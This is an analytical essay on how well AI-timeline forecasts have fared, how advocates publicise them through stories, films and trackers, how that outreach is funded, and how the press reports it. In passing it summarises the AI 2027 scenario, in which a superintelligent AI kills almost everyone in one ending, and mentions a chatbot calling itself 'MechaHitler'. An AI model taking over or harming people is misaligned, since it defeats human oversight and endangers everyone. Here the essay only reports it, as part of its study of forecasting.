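A record of past accuracy would help in choosing between forecasters who disagree by a decade or more. Nobody can yet score the ESPAI dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though, because it hasn't arrived and the dates are still well ahead. Even when 2047 comes, a single event will reveal little. Researchers often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score,

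(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a 50% date gets the same grade whether or not HLMI arrives by then. Showing skill takes many forecasts, preferably with probabilities further from 50%.

The dates given in a few older estimates have already passed. In Michie's 1972 poll, 18 of the 62 answers were twenty years or less, and those were wrong. The median answer was fifty years, which meant 2022, when few people would have said that a machine had reached adult human intelligence.

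The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned online catalogue, lists bolder claims by individuals. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. But a catalogue of failed and still-open predictions can't be used to calculate a success rate. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000 was "more probable than not," and the catalogue counts this as falsified. If Good meant 60%, however, he also gave a 40% chance that there would be no such machine by then.

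### Milestones that have come due

ESPAI also asks about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can be checked. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers to 32 of the 2016 questions. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by the time he scored them, and he judged that ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.27 if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times as soon.

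They did less well at picking which tasks would come first. The median answers gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and machines achieved four of them. The other four were folding laundry, winning at StarCraft and Angry Birds, and winning at Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Machines also achieved six of the 24 tasks given lower chances, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concludes that progress was faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

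Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance would also have expected nine successes and would have scored 0.22, hardly worse than the experts. That comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore treated any probability they gave between 10% and 50% as 10%.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on who scores it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57. Levermore counts it as unmet three years later. They also use different forecasts from the same respondents. Levermore used the median answer of ten years, or 2026, while Zhang and colleagues fitted a combined curve that reached 50% in late 2033. The forecast was therefore more than 13 years too late, about six years too late or not yet wrong, depending on which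 figure is used and whether Agent57 counts.

Poker was less contentious. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of beating humans at it by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019. They expected AI to beat humans at Angry Birds soonest, but it still hadn't by 2022, perhaps because no large laboratory had tried very hard.

The largest miss so far may be in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that in 2023 researchers estimated AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the December 2024 round, the estimated date was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, AI solved the problem less than two years after the December 2024 estimate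 and about 28 years earlier than it predicted.

### When the answers change

Another substitute for scoring HLMI dates is to ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months.

That doesn't prove either date wrong, since good forecasters change their minds after events like the release of ChatGPT. But the narrower forecasts moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, Grace and colleagues found that the dates came only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since a task that people expect within ten years can't move 13 years closer. But compared with 2016, the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, while the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier. Researchers don't seem to base their HLMI dates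 on their expectations about particular tasks.

Anyone who in the summer of 2022 was planning for human-level machine intelligence to arrive around 2060 would have had to revise those plans the following autumn. It seems wise to allow for an error of at least a decade in any such date, far more than the narrow band on the published graph suggests.

The direction of the changes matters too. A forecaster who uses all the available information shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go:

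*p*(today) = expected value of *p*(next year).

Researchers who expect to soon raise their estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2040 should raise it now. Yet ESPAI's estimated date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round. Portfolio calculates that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 while eight years passed. This pattern would appear if researchers were slow to take in evidence of progress. But three changes, one of them tiny, are too few to establish that they are slow, and different people answered each time.

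Zhang and colleagues avoided that last problem by going back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. Their combined date moved 14 years later, which was not a statistically significant change, but a sample of 49 could easily miss a real shift of that size. *Forecasting AI Progress* also reports separate tests for each question format. Among people who estimated probabilities for fixed years, a change as large as theirs would arise by chance about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.03), while the other format showed almost no change (*p* = 0.86). The result is therefore weak evidence that opinions were stable from 2016 to 2019. It is even weaker evidence that individuals kept the same opinions, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in a combined date.

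### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts one year ahead can be scored quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the online publication AI Digest to score 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The forecasters were therefore people close to the AI safety community rather than a cross-section of experts.

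The table shows the five tests of AI ability and two questions about the wider world. Some people also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and the last column shows how often those ranges did.

| Question | Known at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
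| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

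Forecasters did well on the benchmarks, apart from Cybench, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more public concern than there was. OpenAI also raised its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high," which forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The survey was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Combining the two groups of forecasts produced a median almost exactly on target.

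### Who has been too slow

Todd compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders generally overestimated it, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

Todd is also assessing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and that August he joined the LEAP panel. He concludes that his forecasts were better than most, but he openly discusses the bad ones. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score was 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He attributes several of his errors to doubting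 that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

His selection of forecasts could still favor people who expect rapid change, but a project he didn't run had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models beat expectations on three benchmarks and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters' skill evidently carries over less well to AI than to other subjects.

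Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a review of 64 Metaculus questions from two years earlier, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasts were biased towards faster progress. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

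### Claims by company leaders

Todd's verdict on company leaders seems generous compared with the results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small, unsigned website that logs prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, and only the prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

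Five predictions picked for their prominence are weak evidence of how often such people are right. The two verdicts also use different standards, because the Ledger counts a late arrival as a miss while Todd considers how late it was. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. If that is right, Amodei's claim came true at his own company, perhaps a few months late, though the company is hardly typical. Musk's claim, which is the closest of the three to a forecast of HLMI, failed.

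Todd's rule of thumb also allows a larger error than it first seems to. An event predicted in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long as predicted. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in five years, AGI could arrive ten years late. Nobody knows whether errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, but it would be rash to assume that a leader whose coding forecast is off by a few months will be off by only a few months on AGI.

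The AI 2027 scenario has fared fairly well by comparison, though both assessments cited here are its writers' own. Observer reports that in February 2026 they judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had forecast, and Todd cites their later estimate of 70–90%.

### Problems with the yardstick

All this scoring assumes that the tests measure progress consistently, which Costa (2026) disputes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. He tried to build a forecast from public data on 62 AI systems but concluded that the data couldn't support one. Only seven systems had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR measurement of the length of task they could complete. Of the 27 systems whose developers keep the model private, 19 had no available estimate of training computing power.

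The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 measurements in his collection, 52 (73%) came from one METR programme. By a standard index of concentration, this is equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's choice of tasks makes progress look too fast, most of the collection has the same error.

Changing a test can also change the trend. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both its old and its new set of tasks. Each doubling of task length on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (a log-scale slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39). Task length that doubled every six months on the old set would therefore double about every five months on the new one, even with the same AI systems. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only seven systems.

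Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says he chose the sample for his purpose. The concentration figure would probably be lower in a broader sample. But Epoch AI describes similar trouble with the forecasts for 2025. The FrontierMath starting figure of about 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas the same model scored no more than 18.7% in Epoch's tests. A major update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks midway through 2025. The finding that forecasters underestimated revenue doesn't depend on any benchmark, so the audit gives less reason to doubt it.

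### From benchmarks to HLMI

Good benchmark forecasts should raise trust in someone's HLMI date only if people with accurate dates are more likely to make them. For two rival views, such as "before 2030" and "after 2030," the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(track record | first view is right) / P(track record | second view is right).

In the survey that Epoch AI scored, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The last ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* similarly found no significant correlation between how soon researchers expected the milestones and how soon they expected HLMI. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if one thinks the tests leave out most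 of what makes human work difficult.

There is a further reason for caution. HLMI requires every task, so it arrives only with the last one:

*T*(HLMI) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*).

When machines master a task earlier than expected, HLMI comes closer only if that task would otherwise have been among the last they mastered. Mathematics may well have been one of those tasks, since ESPAI respondents expected machines to solve a famous open problem in 2054, 12 years after their date for HLMI. These dates needn't contradict each other, because people haven't solved most of those problems either. The recent results in mathematics are therefore a better reason to suspect that the researchers' HLMI date is too late than any number of accurate benchmark forecasts. But HLMI must also be able to fold laundry, which the researchers expected in 2016 to be feasible within about five and a half years, and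 which was still on Levermore's list of failures in 2023.

Accurate benchmark forecasts should therefore raise trust in HLMI dates only very slightly. Levermore also recommends only a small change in trust, and says he found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods do so over long ones. HLMI is defined by whether machines can do people's work better and more cheaply, so it is more like the revenue question than a benchmark. Forecasters were most overconfident on the revenue question. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the answer, and they were forecasting just one year ahead.

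## The channels advocates use and how they are paid for

Advocates who publicise such uncertain estimates have to decide how much of the uncertainty to convey, and that depends partly on the medium. A story has to set its events in particular months, a petition can omit dates, and a half-hour film has little time to explain how a median differs from a most likely year.

### A story that needs a year

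The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and is stolen by China. By the end of the year the company has a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that does what people want.

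In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose a scenario partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. However, a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. For example, he recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the story assigns to its AI, but the team had to choose some goals.

The format also affects the date, in a way that is easy to miss. Soon after publication a reader wrote an alternative version in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest push the decisive advances into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that this could well happen. Suppose that each of three such shocks has a 30% chance. None of them is likely, so a writer who always picks the likelier option leaves all three out. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

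1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A scenario made up of the most likely steps tends to reach human-level machine intelligence earlier than its author expects, even if the author has judged every step correctly.

The team knew that 2027 was early. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change." Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. Lifland gave AXRP a similar explanation, saying that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The year in the title is therefore partly left over from the first draft, which the team began in early 2024.

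Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single ending would make it look too confident. But both endings follow from the same events of 2027, so they show readers that the outcome is uncertain while making the timing look fixed. The group considered adding another ending, set later, "to communicate that we aren't confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after," according to its fundraising appeal, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*.

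Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Team members also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, which reached far fewer people than the website but let the audience ask how sure the speakers were.

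The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a role-playing exercise through which the group reaches a smaller and more influential audience. Eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing roles such as the US president, China and the head of an AI company. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers at AI companies have taken part. At the time of its appeal, the group had run about 35 of these exercises, with roughly 280 to 490 places in total. The game opens in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built, so players take the date as given and debate what to do next.

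### Online video

80,000 Hours turned the scenario into a film of about half an hour in 2025. The organisation had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By late December the film had 8.9 million views, totalling 1.4 million hours. The average view lasted just over nine minutes, less than a third of the film. The organisation's next film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler," got 2.7 million views, and people shared it far less in group chats and on social media.

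One critic complained that the film doesn't make clear how much of the scenario rests on its authors' own guesses, or that surveyed researchers give much later dates. The 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI is 20 years later than the scenario's, and the date for full automation of labor is 89 years later. A viewer who stopped watching after nine minutes would have learned this only if the film had said it early on.

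Independent creators also cover the subject. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Abramovitch reports that nearly everyone he asked to name an AI safety communicator thought first of Robert Miles, who had been making videos for about ten years. A few said they worked in the field partly because of him. Other creators range from Rational Animations, which makes expensive cartoons, to people filming interviews on small grants.

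### Books, letters and trackers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided giving a date in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but not what will happen if it is built with anything like present methods. A year that passes without superintelligence can't refute this claim, but the claim also gives readers little help in judging whether they have three years to act or thirty. Books are a poor medium for forecast dates anyway, because forecasts can change in the months between the final draft and publication. Kokotajlo's median moved by a year while he was still working on a website.

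Open letters usually leave out forecasts so that people who disagree about timing can sign the same text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and included no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. The institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence mentions "the coming decade," but only in describing the companies' stated goal.

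Trackers, by contrast, show many dates at once. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts how 15 forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026, with approximate confidence intervals. Thirteen are from named people, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the other two are from Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Readers can see from the chart that informed people disagree and change their minds, which is hard to learn from a single date.

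The chart has its own selection problem, because it includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, and most of the researchers who answer surveys have never done that. FutureSearch also applies one definition to everyone, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admits that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch." The company supplied some of the forecasts behind AI 2027, so it is not a detached observer. Its forecasters thought at the time that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than AI 2027 predicted, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

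Most of the people on the chart moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026 everyone who changed their dates moved them earlier again. They follow the same news and read one another's posts, so their 15 opinions are hardly independent. According to the post, its writer also has a fair idea of which way the next revision will go, which a good forecaster shouldn't have.

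### The argument over naming a year

Lifland told AXRP that the title of AI 2027 made people focus on timing more than the team had expected. He thinks this did some good, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, as the team intended. Others fixated on the exact year, or were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median estimate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also defend concrete predictions by arguing that people can check years later who was right. This is a good argument for naming the year you expect. It works less well for AI 2027, because a reader who checks at the end of 2027 will be testing a claim the authors never quite made. If Alexander's description was accurate, there was about an 80% chance from the start that events would lag behind the story.

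In January 2026, newspapers reported that the team behind AI 2027 had changed its mind about its timeline, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team objected that several articles had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. It also conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publishing the scenario, the team had added a note to its front page explaining the difference.

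The same post gives both men's median dates for AGI as far back as the group could trace them. Where a date is only a year, the group assumes the middle of that year.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
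| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2070 date is a rough guess based on Kokotajlo's Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance by 2040. Even so, his date moved about four decades earlier between 2018 and 2022, and the later delay was small by comparison. It still lengthened the wait noticeably, since his median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away nine months later.

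In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts shortened slightly more in August and much more in November. An advocate who changed 2027 to 2030 on their slides in January would have been tempted to change it back by the end of the year.

A modest error in speed can make a forecast that names a year look like a failure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027's story. The story's last year runs from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication, and dividing by 0.65 stretches that to between 2.7 and 4.2 years. At that pace, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This makes no allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, which Lifland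 and Kokotajlo expect. Still, missing by a year and a half over four years is not bad for a forecast, and it would be a pity if the title made people treat it as worthless.

Besides embarrassment, there is a practical danger. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, complains that some people now treat it as the baseline. In his view, a plan that needs more time than that is bad, but so is one that falls apart if nothing decisive happens in 2027. A campaign would fall apart in this way if it had used up its money and its supporters' patience by then.

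Advocates could avoid most of this by giving probabilities for two years. In early 2026 Lifland put Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, with a median around 2030. "A one-in-five chance by the end of 2027 and an even chance by the end of 2030" is short enough for a film or an interview. It is still vivid, and it would not be proved wrong if AGI failed to arrive by the end of 2027. It would not work well as a title, though. The group's next scenario is called *AI 2040*, although it is largely about what governments should do, and Lifland said while the team was writing it that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 by default.

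### Who pays

Surveys are fairly cheap. AI Impacts paid respondents to the 2023 ESPAI about $139,000 if all 2,778 of them accepted the $50. Paying some researchers much more than $50, as Grace suggests for testing participation bias, would multiply this cost, which is already a large item in the budget.

Publicity costs more, mostly in salaries. In 2025, the AI Futures Project told potential donors that it needed $1.9–4.7 million to keep working through the end of 2026, depending on whether it hired nobody or as many as five people. According to a September update on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, it then received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Private donors gave another $3.05 million, bringing the total to $4.49 million, close to the top of the range.

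Some of the same funders also pay for video. Abramovitch counted $2.785 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to Rational Animations, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, gave Miles about $300,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy has therefore supported the 2023 ESPAI, LEAP and Rational Animations, one of the largest channels that tell the public about AI risk, and all three could lose funding if it changed its mind.

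Industry-backed campaigns have much more money. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, over 20 times what the AI Futures Project reported raising a month later. It spends its money on elections to oppose AI laws that it considers too strict, and doesn't need to persuade anyone that AGI is far away. AI companies don't all back the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours regulation.

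### Why funders hesitate

Organisations that do outreach offer funders little evidence of what it achieves. 80,000 Hours knows how many hours people watched but not whether they did anything differently afterwards. Its staff guess that an hour of video is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. The AI 2027 film cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. By that guess, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. 80,000 Hours considers even the upper figure acceptable compared with its other programmes, but a funder comparing films with other options might want a narrower range.

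Another fear is that publicity could speed up the race that advocates want to slow. A minister who watches a film in which China steals an American company's AI in 2027 might decide to regulate AI, or to build it first. Advocates can reply that governments are hearing about early dates anyway. AI 2027 points out in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. But a prediction from a company raising money is easier to dismiss than the same prediction from its critics. If advocates are more believable, as they hope to be, they could also do more to encourage a race.

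Funders worry about polarisation because a cause associated with one party can lose the support of half the legislature. The AI Futures Project's early interviews spanned the political spectrum, from a *New York Times* podcast to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. 80,000 Hours had more trouble with its film about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. Some viewers thought the film was too soft on Musk, and others thought it was too hard on him or too political. The staff took the balance of complaints as a good sign, and it may be, but a film that annoys both sides can still polarise them.

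Many funders in this field also began by paying for research and feel better able to judge it. The AI Futures Project proposed to spend new money on researchers. Austin Chen of Manifund, who approved the group's appeal, questioned this in a comment. He thought a team already full of researchers would gain more from people who can make things for a wide audience, since it had relied on outsiders such as Alexander for the writing. Advocates add that many good communicators couldn't do technical research, so hiring them doesn't take researchers away from it, though it still uses money that could have funded research.

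Some funders and researchers worry that clumsy publicity could do lasting damage. Advocates with experience of publicity tend to answer that a first article or book is unlikely to do such damage, because it is unlikely to convince enough people. That answer eases the worry but gives funders little reason to pay for the article. It also applies less well to a film with nine million views than to an opinion piece.

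### What a dollar of video buys

Abramovitch tried to replace these impressions with a number. He helps to distribute grants through Manifund, which has funded videos on AI safety and was considering doing more of it. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*.

*Qa* rates the audience, with 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher values for people who have influence or are at a turning point in their careers. *Qf* rates how well the video conveys something important, with 1 for an average Miles video. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. He divided the total by the cost of making the videos, including the creators' time, minus any income from advertising or sponsors.

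| Channel | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours' AI 2027 film) | $126,000 | $50,750 in spending and about $75,200 in staff time |
| AI Species | $200,000 | $100,000 in spending and a year of the creator's time |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in income | Partly the host's figures, partly a higher guess for his time |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | Abramovitch's guess of $100,000 a year for ten years |
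| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | The channel's own total, about a quarter above his first estimate |

Abramovitch concludes that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, the most-watched event on American television, would also have bought about 8, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person.

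These comparisons make the channels look better than they should, because much of the 150 to 300 comes from the quality scores. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos got 31.6 million minutes of viewing for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times as many as YouTube advertising gets. But he gave Miles's audience a quality score of 12, which raises the figure to about 380 before any reduction for the message. He set the score that high because so many people in AI safety had mentioned Miles, but those people are not a random sample of his viewers.

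Subtracting income also has an odd effect. It cuts the cost of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, from $750,000 to $250,000, which triples its score. If the podcast earned another $250,000, its cost would be zero and its score infinite. Abramovitch admits that this case "somewhat breaks" his formula. Subtracting income is a sensible way to decide where donations would do most, since a channel that covers its costs needs none, but the resulting scores are little help in judging which videos inform people best.

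A creator whose channels did badly in the ranking replied with a list of errors. Abramovitch had understated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and had counted $24,000 of grant money when the creator had so far used $8,000. Correcting these errors raised the creator's score from 18 to 389. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to one podcast belonged to its whole channel, including popular short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and that the podcast itself had about one million. He said viewers watched only about 12% of his own most popular podcasts, whereas Abramovitch assumed 33% where he had no data. Some channels buy views through advertising. The creator doubted the quality scores because Abramovitch rated Cognitive Revolution's content 12 times as highly as his, even though that podcast had republished one of his interviews.

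The order of the ranking is hard to trust because a correction multiplies one score by more than 20. The broader finding, that successful videos hold people's attention at a lower cost than advertisements do, seems more reliable. Even without quality scores, the AI 2027 film got about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar, based on 80,000 Hours' later and higher figure for its cost.

Funders have to pay for videos before they know which will succeed. If the film had reached only 50,000 views, the most that 80,000 Hours expected, and people had still watched for about nine minutes each, it would have produced about three minutes of viewing per dollar, less than half of what advertising buys. Well-known channels are mostly the ones that did well, so their average is a poor guide to how the next creator will do. Abramovitch acknowledges that he measured average returns, not marginal ones. Mox, a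 venue that Manifund runs, nevertheless cites about 120 minutes per dollar in its announcement of a paid three-month fellowship for 20 new video makers, most of whom will presumably start without an audience.

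## How the press selects and reports the estimates

Advocates who pay for a film can choose its script, but at a newspaper, an editor decides whether to run the story and a reporter decides which numbers to include.

### Getting a date into the news

A forecast for 2047 is awkward to report as news because nothing has happened yet. Marisa Porto, who holds a journalism chair at the University of North Carolina, describes the general problem in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. She says "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace" and that even a day's delay can hurt a story.

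A survey gets around this because its publication is an event. The first ESPAI paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. But the results soon stop being new, and Porto says AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting. For a forecast, follow-up would mean checking which milestones had come due, as Rethink Priorities did seven years later for the 2016 survey.

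Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told Straight Arrow News that reporters focus on big model releases and tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for *The Atlantic*, described a "swarming effect," in which journalists write about whatever their social media feeds are discussing. Both habits favour sources who make announcements over those who survey experts.

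Advocates can write opinion pieces instead of waiting for an event. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, describes doing this in *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets*. It set up a website and a legal entity, found academics willing to be co-authors, and hired a publicist with experience in journalism. Then it wrote to journalists who had shown an interest in the subject, and resubmitted when they said no. Leading newspapers eventually printed four of its first six pieces.

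The group also counted articles about AI and existential risk. In 2021 the Dutch national print media published seven without its help, and it added two, an increase of 29% against a target of 25%. If it had added only one, the increase would have been 14%, so the percentage is less informative than how few articles the country's newspapers ran on their own that year.

After the first opinion pieces, a leading columnist took up the subject and another journalist planned a long article. The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that most persuasion happens in person, and it hosted drinks where journalists could meet researchers. If that is right, an estimate may reach the public partly because its author knows someone at a newspaper.

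Some advocates avoid the press because they expect journalists to misquote them. The Dutch group reported that more than 90% of the few dozen other mainstream articles it had seen were free of such problems, though an organisation that seeks coverage may judge it leniently. Others think a few errors are acceptable if the coverage brings attention. A commenter on *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage* objected that seeking publicity "even if they get the details wrong" is the opposite of using evidence and reason. The objection is stronger for timelines than for a general warning, because readers learn very little from a date without the definition of human-level intelligence and the probability attached to it.

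### Reasons for distrust

Many journalists and commentators doubt that anyone can make such forecasts. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the *Guardian* that percentage chances of human extinction are unscientific because they can't be confirmed or refuted. Her criticism applies less to timelines. A single date for a 50% chance of human-level intelligence can't be refuted either, but when a survey also asks about dozens of nearer milestones, critics can check those forecasts against what happens.

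In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Company leaders do have a mixed record, but LEAP's results give little support to the idea that the industry as a whole forecasts differently from other experts. Of 408 comparisons between LEAP's groups of experts, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

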